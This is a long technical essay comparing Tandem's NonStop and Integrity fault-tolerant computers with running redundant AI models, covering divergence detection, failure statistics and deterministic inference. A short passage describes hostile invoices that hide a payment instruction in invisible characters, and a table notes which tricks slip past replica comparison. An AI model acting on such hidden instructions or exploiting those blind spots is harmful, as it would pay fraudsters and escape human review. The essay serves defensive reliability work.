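# Running redundant AI systems to detect divergent outputs: lessons from Tandem's Integrity and NonStop computers

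## What Tandem built: NonStop and Integrity

Tandem Computers was an American manufacturer of fault-tolerant computers, which keep working correctly when a part fails. James Treybig and three colleagues founded the company in Cupertino, California, in 1974. Its customers were mostly organizations where a stopped computer could lose money or endanger lives, such as banks with cash-machine networks, stock exchanges, telephone companies and emergency call centers. Tandem sold two lines of computers. The NonStop line, which first shipped to Citibank in 1976, used independent processors that could take over each other's work. The Integrity line, which followed around 1990, ran one program on several processors at once and compared the results.

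Both designs rely on redundancy, but for different purposes, and the difference matters to anyone who runs two or more AI models and wants to know when one has gone wrong. An operator can give several models the same task and compare their answers, as the Integrity machines did with processors. Or the operator can let one model work and keep another ready to replace it, which is closer to NonStop. In both arrangements the systems are replicas, meaning that each can do the same task, so its output can be used to check another's or replace it.

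The Integrity S2, the machine that matters most here, had three processors, each with its own clock. The Integrity is often wrongly described as having two processors in tight lock-step. Lock-step means running the same instructions on several processors at the same time and comparing the results, and it is tight when the processors share a clock. Tandem used tightly lock-stepped pairs inside the processors of many NonStop machines.

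The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Two machines that load the same weights run the same model. To produce an answer, software picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities is called sampling, and it can make one model give different answers to the same question. An AI agent is a model plus software that carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as running a program or sending a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. An agent can therefore act on a wrong output before anyone has read it.

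### NonStop: separate processors and process pairs

In the 1970s, a customer who wanted a computer that never stopped could buy one with two processors, but that was seldom enough. *The Tandem 16* (Katzman, 1977), which describes the first NonStop machine, lists single faults that could still stop the whole system: a failed power supply in the switch between the processors, a faulty chip in a disk controller, or a fault in a memory that both processors used. Tandem set out to build a machine that would keep running through any single failure.

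The NonStop gave each processor its own memory, power supply and channel to disks and terminals. A machine held between two and sixteen processors, connected by two separate buses. Each disk or terminal controller was connected to two processors and drew current from two power supplies at once. Tandem's engineers had first planned to use relays to switch a controller over when its supply failed. They dropped the idea, partly because relays can themselves fail in ways that are hard to handle, and partly because the controllers lost power during the switch.

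In a shared-nothing architecture like this one, processors have separate memories and communicate only by messages. Bartlett (1981) explained in *A NonStop Kernel* how the operating system applied this principle in software. Programs exchange almost all information in messages, even when they run on the same processor, and a message contains a copy of the data, never a pointer to a shared original. To send a message between processors, the system splits it into packets, each with a sequence number and a checksum (a number computed from the contents to detect damage in transit). If no acknowledgement arrives within a second, the sender tries again on the other bus.

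Separation limits how far a fault can spread. Bartlett assumed that a fault in a processor, its memory or its power supply would disable at most that processor. A broken processor cannot overwrite its neighbor's memory, but it can still send its neighbor a wrong number in a valid packet. The checksum protects the data during transmission but doesn't check whether it was correct before it was sent.

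The other half of the design is the process pair, which consists of a primary process (a running program) on one processor and a backup process on another. The primary does the work. For example, when it receives a request to open a file, it sends the backup a checkpoint, a message with the state the backup would need to continue the work.

Every second, each processor sends a short packet, which Tandem later named an "I'm Alive" message, over both buses to every processor in the machine. Every two seconds, each processor checks whether it has received one from each of the others. If a processor has sent nothing, the rest treat it as down and cancel its outstanding messages. The backup process then becomes the primary and continues from the last checkpoint, which is called takeover. Programs that were using the service do not have to find the new primary, because each processor keeps a table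 that links the service's name to the two processes behind it. When a message to the first process fails, the message system swaps the two entries and sends the message again.

Takeover after a processor failure usually took a few seconds, according to *NonStop Advanced Architecture* (Bernick, Bruckert and colleagues, 2005). That is too slow for the most demanding real-time control but acceptable for card payments.

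The arrangement is also cheap, because every processor does useful work instead of sitting idle until another fails. The machine only needs enough spare capacity to absorb the load of one lost processor. *How does HP/Tandem NonStop achieve single failure* (2022), a discussion on the community forum of NonStop's present owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), gives the rule of thumb that each server should run at no more than 75 percent of capacity when there are four, and no more than 50 percent when there are two. In a system that compares copies, every extra copy repeats work that another processor is already doing, so the customer pays two or three times for one processor's output.

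### Why a backup does not detect errors

A NonStop backup saves computation by not repeating the primary's work, so it produces no second output to compare with the primary's.

Suppose a faulty circuit in the primary's processor adds 900 dollars to an account instead of 90. The processor keeps sending its "I'm Alive" messages, so the backup doesn't take over. The backup hasn't done the addition itself, so there is no second result to compare with the first. The next checkpoint may copy the wrong balance to the backup, which would then continue from it after a later takeover. Process pairs only handle processors that have stopped, so they need another mechanism to stop a processor that produces wrong results.

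Tandem's solution was to make each processor fail-fast, or built to either give a correct result or stop at once, so that a wrong result does not spread. Each processor detects its own failures, and takeover by a backup only restores service afterwards. Scott Chan and Robert Jardine, two of Tandem's processor designers, wrote in the company's *Tandem Systems Review* (1991) that once the system can survive the loss of a processor, the processor only has to halt quickly after detecting a failure. Halting quickly keeps corrupt data out of the database and shortens the wait for the backup.

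Availability and data integrity are also measured separately. Bernick and colleagues put the availability of well-managed NonStop systems at 99.999 percent, counting unplanned outages that customers attributed to NonStop. Their target for data integrity was less than one undetected error per processor in a billion hours of operation, which they said was at most a hundredth of the rate expected from an unchecked microprocessor. A system that always answered but was sometimes wrong would do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

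One of Tandem's methods for detecting errors was to run two copies of a processor chip in tight lock-step, as in the NonStop CLX, a small machine from 1987. In Bernick and colleagues' description of such a pair, both chips run from the same clock, and a comparator checks their outputs against each other after each operation and signals any discrepancy immediately. This arrangement, called dual redundancy, can reveal a fault, but when the two replicas disagree it is often impossible to tell which one is faulty. The ambiguity does little harm in a NonStop machine because recovery does not depend on knowing which chip failed. The whole processor stops, including both chips, and backups on other processors take over the work.

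The NonStop Cyclone of 1989 was a much larger machine, and Chan and Jardine judged it impractical to duplicate a processor of that size, so they relied on internal checks. The most common was parity, an extra bit that records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so that a single flipped bit can be detected. Parity works directly for parts that only store or move data, but an adder changes the data, so the Cyclone used parity prediction there. A separate circuit used only the inputs and their parity bits to calculate what the parity of the correct sum should be. If the adder produced a wrong sum, it was passed on with the correct sum's parity bit, and a later checker detected the mismatch.

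The Cyclone's hardware checked each multiplication by running it a second time with the two numbers exchanged and one of them shifted by some binary places, then comparing the results. The change of form matters because a permanently broken circuit that performs exactly the same operation twice will tend to make the same mistake twice, and the comparison will pass. The second run used cycles in which the multiplier would otherwise have been idle, so the check barely slowed the machine.

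Each Cyclone processor had about 500 hardware error detectors. When one found a fault the processor could not correct, the processor shut itself down within two clock cycles, before any corrupt data could leave it.

The sources disagree about how widely NonStop machines used lock-stepped pairs. Bernick and colleagues wrote in 2005 that all NonStop processors of the previous sixteen years had used tightly lock-stepped microprocessors, a period that reaches back to the Cyclone's launch. According to the 1991 account, however, the Cyclone's processor filled several circuit boards and was not a microprocessor. Jardine was an author of both. The earlier article is the better evidence because the people who designed the machine wrote it while Tandem was selling it, and Bernick and colleagues probably meant only the microprocessor-based models. The Cyclone's disk and terminal controllers did work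 by duplication and comparison, using pairs of lock-stepped microprocessors.

An operator who adds only a standby AI model can recover from a crash but can't detect a wrong answer. If the working model's server crashes, a regular signal like "I'm Alive" stops, and the standby can take over. If the model instead returns a fluent wrong answer, the signal continues and the server appears healthy. A standby that has only received the working model's notes has no answer of its own to compare with the wrong one, and it may inherit the mistake through those notes.

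### The Integrity S2: three processors and a vote

Tandem built the Integrity line for a different market. Many customers wanted a fault-tolerant machine that ran Unix, which had a great deal of standard software, and NonStop's message-based operating system did not suit that need. Peter Norwood, who described the S2 in the same issue of the Tandem Computers journal, noted that other manufacturers had rewritten Unix to suit fault-tolerant hardware and that customers then had trouble moving their programs to the rewritten versions. Tandem put most of the fault tolerance into the hardware and kept Unix standard so that application programs would need no changes.

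The S2 used triple redundancy. Its three processor modules, each with a MIPS R2000 microprocessor and its own local memory, executed the same stream of instructions and appeared to the rest of the machine as one processor. With three replicas, a voter, which compares the outputs and picks the majority, can identify a single faulty replica.

Each module had its own oscillator, and no two oscillators run at exactly the same speed, so the processors drifted slightly out of step. Tandem accepted this drift because tight lock-step was difficult at the R2000's clock speed of 16.67 megahertz, which was high at the time. It aligned the three processors only at chosen points, a method known as loose synchronization. One such point was the interrupt, an outside signal, such as one from a disk, that makes a processor pause its program to handle something else. If the three processors paused at different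 places in the program, they would execute different instructions, and their outputs would differ although none of them was faulty. The hardware therefore brought all three to the same point in the program before it delivered the interrupt.

Most of the time the three processors ran from their local memories without being checked, so an error could exist inside a processor module for a while. It had to pass a vote before it could reach anything permanent. The voter compared what the processors sent when they needed global memory, a slower store that all three shared, or had an interrupt to process. If one differed from the other two, the voter treated it as faulty and isolated it before its data could enter global memory, and the other two carried on.

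According to the news site Tech Monitor, the machine ran diagnostic tests on the outvoted processor. It raised an alert if the tests found a defect; otherwise, it treated the error as temporary and switched the processor back in.

A single voter would have been a new weak point, so the S2 had two, each with self-checking circuits. Each sat on its own board with its own copy of global memory. The processors always read from the primary board, and the software changed which board was primary from time to time.

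The vote checked only the data that passed through it. Tandem used ordinary disk controllers from other manufacturers, which had no internal checks of this kind, and a faulty one could corrupt data after the three processors had agreed on it. The S2 therefore computed a checksum for data on its way to disk and checked it when reading the data back. It could also keep a second copy on another disk in case the checksum failed.

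The vote also could not catch a mistake that all three processors made together. Norwood acknowledged that the S2 had three processors but logically one instruction stream, so a bug in the Unix kernel, the core of the operating system, would crash or hang all three "in exactly the same way." The redundant hardware did not help with such bugs, so Tandem had to address them one at a time. Its engineers built a database of more than 800 places where a standard Unix kernel would deliberately shut itself down or test for a dangerous condition. They estimated how likely each shutdown was and used the ranking to decide where to write recovery routines first. Voting among three copies of an AI model has a similar limitation when the fault is in the weights they share.

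NonStop, which did no comparison, had an advantage over the S2 on one point, intermittent software faults. Chan and Jardine claimed that process pairs could survive these as well as hardware faults, while systems with redundancy only in their hardware could not survive the software faults. A NonStop backup resumes from a checkpoint on a different processor at a later moment, so the circumstances that made the primary fail may not recur. The S2's three processors were designed to meet the same circumstances at the same point in the program.

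Some Integrity models had four processors rather than three, arranged as two lock-stepped pairs. When the processors in a pair produced different outputs, the machine stopped using that pair and moved its work to the other, whose state was already up to date.

### What became of the two lines

Compaq bought Tandem in 1997, Hewlett-Packard (HP) merged with Compaq in 2002, and the NonStop business went to HPE when HP split in 2015. The Unix-based Integrity line has ended, but HP later, somewhat confusingly, used the name "Integrity" for its servers with Intel's Itanium processor. The "Integrity NonStop" machines among them belong to the NonStop family, but they adopted a method similar to the S2's. In the NonStop Advanced Architecture of 2005, two or three loosely synchronized processors made up each NonStop processor, and a voter compared their outputs.

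HPE still sells NonStop, now with Intel Xeon processors. In *Hewlett Packard Enterprise enhances robust compute platforms for mission-critical operations* (2025), HPE announced two models, the Nonstop Compute NS5 X5 and NS9 X5, and named payment processors, retailers, manufacturers and transport businesses among the line's users. The hardware is now fairly ordinary. Mark Pollans, the product manager, said in Connect2NonStop's *HPE Doubles Down on HPE Nonstop Compute* that the NS9 X5's processors are based on the ProLiant DL380, a standard HPE server. NonStop still uses process pairs, and an HPE brochure attributes the line's availability to hardware fault tolerance combined with "software process-pair fault tolerance."

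It is harder to establish whether today's NonStop processors still compare outputs. The fullest public explanation of how a current system detects a failure is in *How does HP/Tandem NonStop achieve single failure*, and the method would have been familiar to Bartlett. Independent servers that share neither disk nor memory signal each other about once a second. If one sends no signal for two cycles, the others mark it as down and take over its work. Neither this explanation nor the interview with Pollans mentions comparing outputs, but neither states that HPE has stopped doing so.

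The omission suggests that it has, but a forum answer and a product interview are weak evidence about a processor's internals. In 2005, Bernick and colleagues considered the lack of self-checking in standard servers a significant problem, and they compared outputs to solve it. Without that comparison or a substitute for it, a NonStop system would still recover from a server that stops responding, but it would have a weaker defense against one that keeps running and produces wrong results.

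## Deciding which faults the redundancy must catch

An operator planning redundancy needs to know what is likely to go wrong, and Tandem had unusually good records of failures. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Tandem computer scientist Jim Gray analyzed the failures that NonStop customers had reported over seven months. The sample covered more than 2,000 systems, with a combined running time of over 1,300 years. Customers reported 166 system failures, or about one for every 7.8 years of running time.

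About a third of these were recurring problems in new products that still had many bugs. Gray set them aside, together with failures of disks that had no duplicate, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause. Administration, meaning the work of maintaining, configuring and operating the machines, accounted for 42 percent, software for 25 percent, hardware for 18 percent and the environment, mostly power cuts, for 14 percent. (Another 3 percent had unknown causes, and the published figures total slightly more than 100.) In some of the administration cases, a technician caused a second failure on top of the first by typing the wrong command or unplugging the wrong module.

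Duplicating the hardware had worked against hardware faults. Gray estimated that the systems had suffered about 50,000 of them, and that fewer than one in a thousand caused a double failure or interrupted service. But duplication didn't remove the larger causes of failure, because a second processor doesn't help against a mistyped command or a bug that appears every time the program runs.

The percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because Gray found roughly the same proportions in conventional computers. NonStop systems also failed far less often from software and human error, so their design must have helped with more than hardware. The later figures are clearer. In *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (1990), Gray attributed 62 percent of reported outages to software and 15 percent to operations, and hardware was no longer a major source. Customers tended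 not to report their own mistakes, so the true share of human error was probably higher than in either census.

Microsoft's AI services have a similar mix of causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious incidents in those services between June 2020 and February 2024. It attributed 27.2 percent to infrastructure, 24.5 percent to configuration, 21.5 percent to code bugs, 14.1 percent to incorrect use by customers and 12.7 percent to operators' errors. Hardware failures are part of a subgroup of the infrastructure incidents, and this subgroup made up 17.8 percent of all the incidents. That is close to Gray's figure for hardware, though the categories don't match exactly.

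Neither study counts every wrong answer. Gray counted systems that stopped working, and most of the Microsoft incidents were slow service or failed deployments. The model ran normally but returned invalid output in only 14.5 percent of the Microsoft incidents, and users, rather than the automatic monitors, often noticed the problem. That figure also leaves out the ordinary mistakes of a model working as designed, since nobody opens an incident report for each one.

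### Six ways to a wrong decision

Suppose a company's AI agent reads 10,000 invoices a day and decides whether to pay each one or hold it for a person to check, and that every model the company could use is wrong on 2 percent of them, or 200 a day. In some of these errors the agent pays a fraudulent bill, and in others it delays a legitimate one. The numbers are invented, but they let us count the errors a comparison would catch.

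False agreement occurs when two replicas give the same wrong answer, so comparing them raises no alarm. If there are only two possible decisions on an invoice, two models that are both wrong always agree, so a second model can expose the first model's error only when the second is right.

A wrong decision may start in the hardware. Processors sometimes miscalculate without leaving a detectable trace, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate in its data centers at about one fault per thousand devices.

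A corrupted model often produces plausible text instead of obvious gibberish. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of small language models that were solving mathematics and programming problems. At low error rates, most of the spoiled answers were grammatical and coherent but contained faulty reasoning. Nonsense became the main failure only at higher rates. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped a single bit per run in three models. Average accuracy fell by between almost nothing and 5 percentage points (from 42.4 to 37.4 percent on one programming test), depending on the task and when the fault occurred. Both groups simulated the faults in small models, so their results are better evidence of what corruption looks like than of how often it happens.

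The fault may also lie in serving, the work of loading a model onto machines and running it for users. A server can load the wrong weights, or its numerical code can contain a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

Even when the model and server are working properly, random sampling can produce a wrong decision. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of choosing "hold" for an invoice, which is correct, and a 10 percent chance of choosing "pay". If the company submits the invoice twice with fresh random numbers, the two decisions will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and both will be wrong 1 percent of the time.

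Errors learned in training are harder to catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. They measured such errors in two families of models on two sets of factual questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking the same model again may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

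The fault can also be in the input. An invoice may contain a fraudster's bank details, or text written to steer the model. Chen and colleagues describe characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model still processes. An instruction to pay written in such characters would reach the agent without any clerk seeing it.

Finally, the operator may give the wrong instructions, the nearest equivalent to Gray's largest category. The company might tell the agent to approve every invoice under 5,000 dollars when its real limit is 500. Some bad instructions look harmless. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep its messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing the two models' scores would not have revealed the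 drop.

### What each arrangement would reveal

The company could add a second system in several ways. It could run another copy of the same weights with identical sampling, meaning the same input, settings and seed (the number that determines the "random" choices). It could run the same weights with a new seed, or with a different context, such as a reworded task or the supplier's payment history. It could use a different model. Or it could keep a standby that does no work until the first system stops.

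The table gives the chance of a mismatch (a difference that the comparator counts) when a fault has made the first system's decision wrong. These chances apply when the two systems run on separate machines.

| Fault | Same weights, identical sampling | Same weights, sampled again | Same weights, different context | Different models | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted hardware result | Yes: the healthy copy decides differently | Usually, but it looks like chance variation | Usually, but it looks like an effect of the context | Usually, but it looks like an ordinary disagreement | No: there is no second decision |
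| Serving error | Only if one copy has it; shared code or weights spoil both alike | Only if one copy has it, with rare exceptions due to chance | Usually only if one copy has it, though a bug may affect some texts and not others | Usually: wrong weights affect one model, but both may run on the same faulty code | No: the faulty server still responds |
| Chance variation in sampling | No: both copies make the same random choices | Usually: a new sample will probably give the likelier, correct answer | Usually: the second copy makes its own random choices | Usually: the second model makes its own random choices | No: nothing samples a second time |
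| Error learned in training | No: the same weights repeat it | Rarely: a firmly learned error recurs in every sample | Sometimes: new wording or added facts may avoid it | Often: the second model may not have learned it | No: there is no second decision |
| Misleading or hostile input | No: both copies process the same text | Sometimes: a trick may work only on some samples | Often, if the new context omits the text or contradicts it | Sometimes: a trick may work on one model, but a good forgery misleads both | No: the standby may even inherit the text |
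| Wrong instruction from the operator | No: both copies follow it | Rarely: both copies usually follow it | Only if someone wrote the second instructions independently | Rarely: both models usually follow it | No: the standby would follow it too |

A standby is still useful for the slow or failed services that make up most of the Microsoft incidents. The other arrangements depend on the replicas being separate where the fault occurs, and two copies on different machines may still share resources. For example, servers often store the processed form of a prompt's opening and reuse it for later requests. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) found that one flipped bit in such a store could silently change the answers to later requests. Two copies that used the same store could both give wrong answers.

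Using different models is the best general defense against learned errors, but the table lists it as "often" rather than "yes" because different models still share some errors. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 percent of one model's self-consistent errors recurred consistently in a model from another family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

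A mismatch is also much easier to interpret in some columns than in others. When two copies use identical sampling, working machines should nearly always agree, so a mismatch points to a fault in the computation. Two different models disagree even when everything is working. In the invoice example, each model is wrong on 200 invoices a day, so the two could disagree on as many as 400 without any fault, and five more wrong decisions caused by a faulty chip would be very hard to notice.

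### Faithful computation and correct answers

The company is really asking two questions. Did this copy compute what the model should compute? And is the model's answer right?

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition of faithful computation. A specification fixes the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. A provider has computed faithfully if its output differs from the specified result only through harmless numerical noise. This definition doesn't cover whether the output is true, so a model may compute every token faithfully and still pay a forged invoice. A corrupted chip may also happen to produce the right decision.

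Suppose the company runs two copies with identical sampling, and a bad chip in one of them spoils five decisions a day that would otherwise have been right. That copy now makes 205 errors. The comparator flags these five and so detects the bad chip, but it cannot flag the other 200 because both copies make them. Its detection coverage, the share of the system's errors that the comparison exposes, is 5 out of 205, or about 2.4 percent.

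If the second system is a different model, the comparison exposes each of the 205 errors on which that model is right. Checking answers depends on this property, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) bases its measure of shared failure on it, leaving out the cases where both models are correct and testing whether the second model exposes the first one's errors. However, the company can no longer tell from a mismatch whether the chip or the model was at fault. To find out, it would have to run the invoice again on another machine with the original weights and seed.

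Tandem's comparators checked only whether the processors executed the program correctly. This was reasonable because a processor's instruction set defines the correct result of every operation, and programmers dealt with mistakes in the program separately. In a language model, the weights contain much of what a programmer would once have written, including many of the mistakes. A company that rents computing from an outside provider has good reason to check that the provider runs the right model correctly, but this check will not reduce the 200 bad decisions a day, which may be its main worry.

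## Running two copies of one model in step

Comparing two copies of one model works as a fault detector only if healthy copies produce the same output. That is harder to ensure than it sounds, even after the operator has removed the randomness of sampling. The operator can remove it by giving both copies the same random seed, or by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token.

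In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large version of Alibaba's model Qwen3. It got 80 different answers. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and no machine was faulty.

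### Why healthy copies differ

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 is lost in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

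A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. It usually runs on GPUs, chips with many small processing units (cores) that work at the same time. The routines that compute a model's output generally avoid adding numbers in the order the cores finish, although that unpredictable order is a common explanation for why the order of addition varies. In one test, a large matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, down to the last bit.

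The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. Servers process requests in batches because this is much faster than handling them one by one. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so two healthy copies on two servers will often have different batch sizes and produce slightly different numbers.

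Usually this does no harm, because the most probable token is far ahead of the next one, but there is a risk when the two are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. In about 1 percent of them, the leading token was at most 10 percent more probable than the runner-up. In roughly one in 10,000, its lead was at most 0.1 percent.

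In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities vary when a question shares a batch with different questions. They tested four models on chips from Nvidia and Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar for all the models and chips. A model that is usually confident or gives short answers should therefore diverge less often. Fu and colleagues suggest that an operator may be able to estimate the risk of divergence from the probabilities in a single run.

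After one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too, because the model computes every later token from text that includes it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then in batches that varied with the load. Most answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for their full 512 tokens. After the first difference, most answers differed again almost immediately. The researchers compared the texts position by position, so one extra word could shift all the later text and produce mismatches even if the meaning stayed the same.

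A small risk per token can become a large risk per answer. If each of L tokens independently has a chance p of changing, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 18 percent for an answer of 2,000 tokens and about 63 percent for 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce on a long task.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some work. Gond and colleagues built a system that finds and corrects these changes, so its corrections give a rough count of them. It made 96 corrections on 4,096 requests from real chatbot conversations, or about one for every 8,000 to 9,000 tokens. It made about one for every 240 tokens with scientific papers as input, and none in about a million tokens on one set of artificial prompts. The formula is also only approximate. Cooper and colleagues used it to predict how often answers would differ between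 GPUs, and their typical prediction was one and a half times the measured rate.

Suppose the company with 10,000 invoices a day runs two copies with identical sampling, and each writes 2,000 tokens about every invoice. If the copies have a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, comparing the full texts would produce about 1,800 mismatches a day from healthy machines. Five wrong decisions caused by a faulty chip would be hard to find among them. Many of the 1,800 pairs would still reach the same decision, so comparing only the decisions would produce fewer false alarms.

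### HP's solution to a similar problem

HP's engineers had a similar problem with processors. By 2005 they had concluded that future NonStop machines could not use tight lock-step, because newer microprocessors varied too much in ways that were harmless in ordinary use. Bernick and colleagues noted that chips changed their clock speed to save power, and that a single chip could contain several clocks. When two signals arrived at nearly the same time, a circuit might handle either one first. Smaller transistors also had more temporary errors, and the routine that corrected an error on one chip would make that chip fall behind its partner. A comparator that checked every operation would have treated all of these differences as failures.

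Another reason was that new chips each contained several processors. One broken chip could therefore disable more than one processor, which the older NonStop design could not tolerate.

In the new design, the NonStop Advanced Architecture, loose synchronization let one microprocessor wait for slow memory or correct an error while another ran ahead. HP could also combine different versions of a microprocessor. But as with interrupts on the S2, anything that might change the program's course had to take effect at the same point on every microprocessor.

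To handle interrupts, HP's engineers placed numbered meeting points throughout the operating system's code. When an interrupt arrived, each microprocessor proposed a meeting point slightly ahead. They all adopted the highest number proposed, and each handled the interrupt when it reached that point.

Each microprocessor's own timer would have given a slightly different time of day, so the voter hardware supplied one value to all of them. Incoming data also reached each memory at a slightly different moment, so the operating system blocked access to the data until every microprocessor had its copy. A program that tried to read it early had to wait.

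Some programs ran for a long time without reaching a meeting point, and HP had two methods for bringing the microprocessors back into step. The first copied one microprocessor's values to the others wherever they might differ, which Bernick and colleagues acknowledged could also copy an error. The second copied nothing and ran the other microprocessors forward until they caught up with the one furthest ahead. The first method would be risky with two language models, because replacing one copy's text with the other's would bring them back into agreement but could also spread a wrong answer and destroy the evidence of a fault.

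HP's engineers also gave up some of the microprocessor's speed features because these could have made the memories differ. They expected the whole design to reduce performance by 5 to 10 percent compared with an ordinary processor.

### Giving both copies the same inputs

Two copies of a language model need to process exactly the same tokens, including any text that software adds to the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, some copies received a different prompt from others. Up to 37.6 percent of prompts then gave different results on different GPUs, which looked just like a hardware effect, although the results would have matched if the dates had been the same. The researchers solved this by using one date for every test, much as HP had given all its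 microprocessors one clock value.

With random sampling, both copies must also make the same random choice at each token. The usual sampling routine does not ensure this when requests share a batch. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, therefore accepts a separate seed for each request, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. It uses the seed to compute a random-looking number to add to each candidate token's score, then picks the token with the highest total, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

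Retrieved documents and tool results correspond to HP's incoming data. Suppose one copy of the invoice agent looks up a supplier's payment history just before a payment is recorded, and the other looks it up just after. They see different histories, and each may make the right decision for the history it sees. To avoid this, the operator can run each lookup once, store the result and make the copies wait until it is available to both. If the copies request different lookups, they have already diverged, and giving them the same result would hide the divergence.

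Events that arrive during a run must enter both copies' text at the same place, just as redundant processors had to handle interrupts at the same point in the program. For example, an agent may start several searches at once. If its software inserts the results in the order they arrive, the two copies may receive the same documents in different orders, and so different prompts. Inserting the results in a fixed order avoids this.

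### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Two servers given identical inputs can still produce different outputs if their batch sizes differ. In principle, the operator could avoid this without special arithmetic by giving two identical servers the same requests in the same batches. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server's results repeat under those conditions. But the two servers would have to make the same scheduling decision at every step, and a request that reached one of them slightly late could change a batch. The operator could also process each request alone, but Gond and colleagues warn that this makes a server far slower.

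A more practical method is batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to change only three kinds of operation: normalization (which rescales numbers), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, the lab divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made the operation about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's standard routine.

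Attention was harder because its sums grow with the length of the text, and the software has to split them to use the whole GPU. It normally chooses the number of parts based on how busy the cores are, so it might split 1,000 items into four parts of 250. The researchers instead fixed the size of each part. With a size of 256, 1,000 items always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many requests the server is handling.

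With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The changes also slowed generation considerably. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code.

SGLang's developers adopted the method and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent. In their tests, which repeated prompts 50 times in varying batches, ordinary code produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the new mode always produced one. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for reproducing results. At its release, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Models split across more than two GPUs also needed changes.

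Gond and colleagues objected that batch-invariant code slows every request in a batch even if only one needs repeatable output. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, SGLang switched the whole batch to the slower code and the rate fell by 56 percent, to about 415.

An alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens with the fast, ordinary code. It then runs a block of those tokens through the same model again. This second pass always processes the same number of tokens, so the additions happen in the same order every time. If the second pass gives the same tokens, LLM-42 releases them to the user. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next token from the second pass, and generates the rest again from there. It also replaces the stored results of the fast computation with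 those of the second pass, since small differences in them could affect later tokens.

Checking is fast because the model can process a whole block at once, while it has to generate tokens one at a time. Larger blocks take less time per token to check, but a single difference then wastes more work. LLM-42 recomputed about 7 percent of tokens with 32-token blocks and about 46 percent with 256-token blocks. The researchers therefore checked small blocks from several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2 percent below the ordinary rate.

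This suits an operator who wants to check only some tasks. To detect faults, however, the operator still has to compare the released text with that of a copy on another machine. LLM-42's second pass can't replace that copy, because it runs on the same machine with the same weights, and LLM-42 treats every difference as rounding. If a fault causes a wrong token in the fast pass, LLM-42 will probably correct it without raising an alarm. If the fault is in the second pass, LLM-42 will release the wrong token.

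Thinking Machines Lab's code and LLM-42 both assume that the copies run on the same type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues worked on the case where the GPUs differ. They ran three small models on four sets of test questions, using three generations of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). With ordinary code, the answer text differed on at least one of the GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of the questions, depending on the test.

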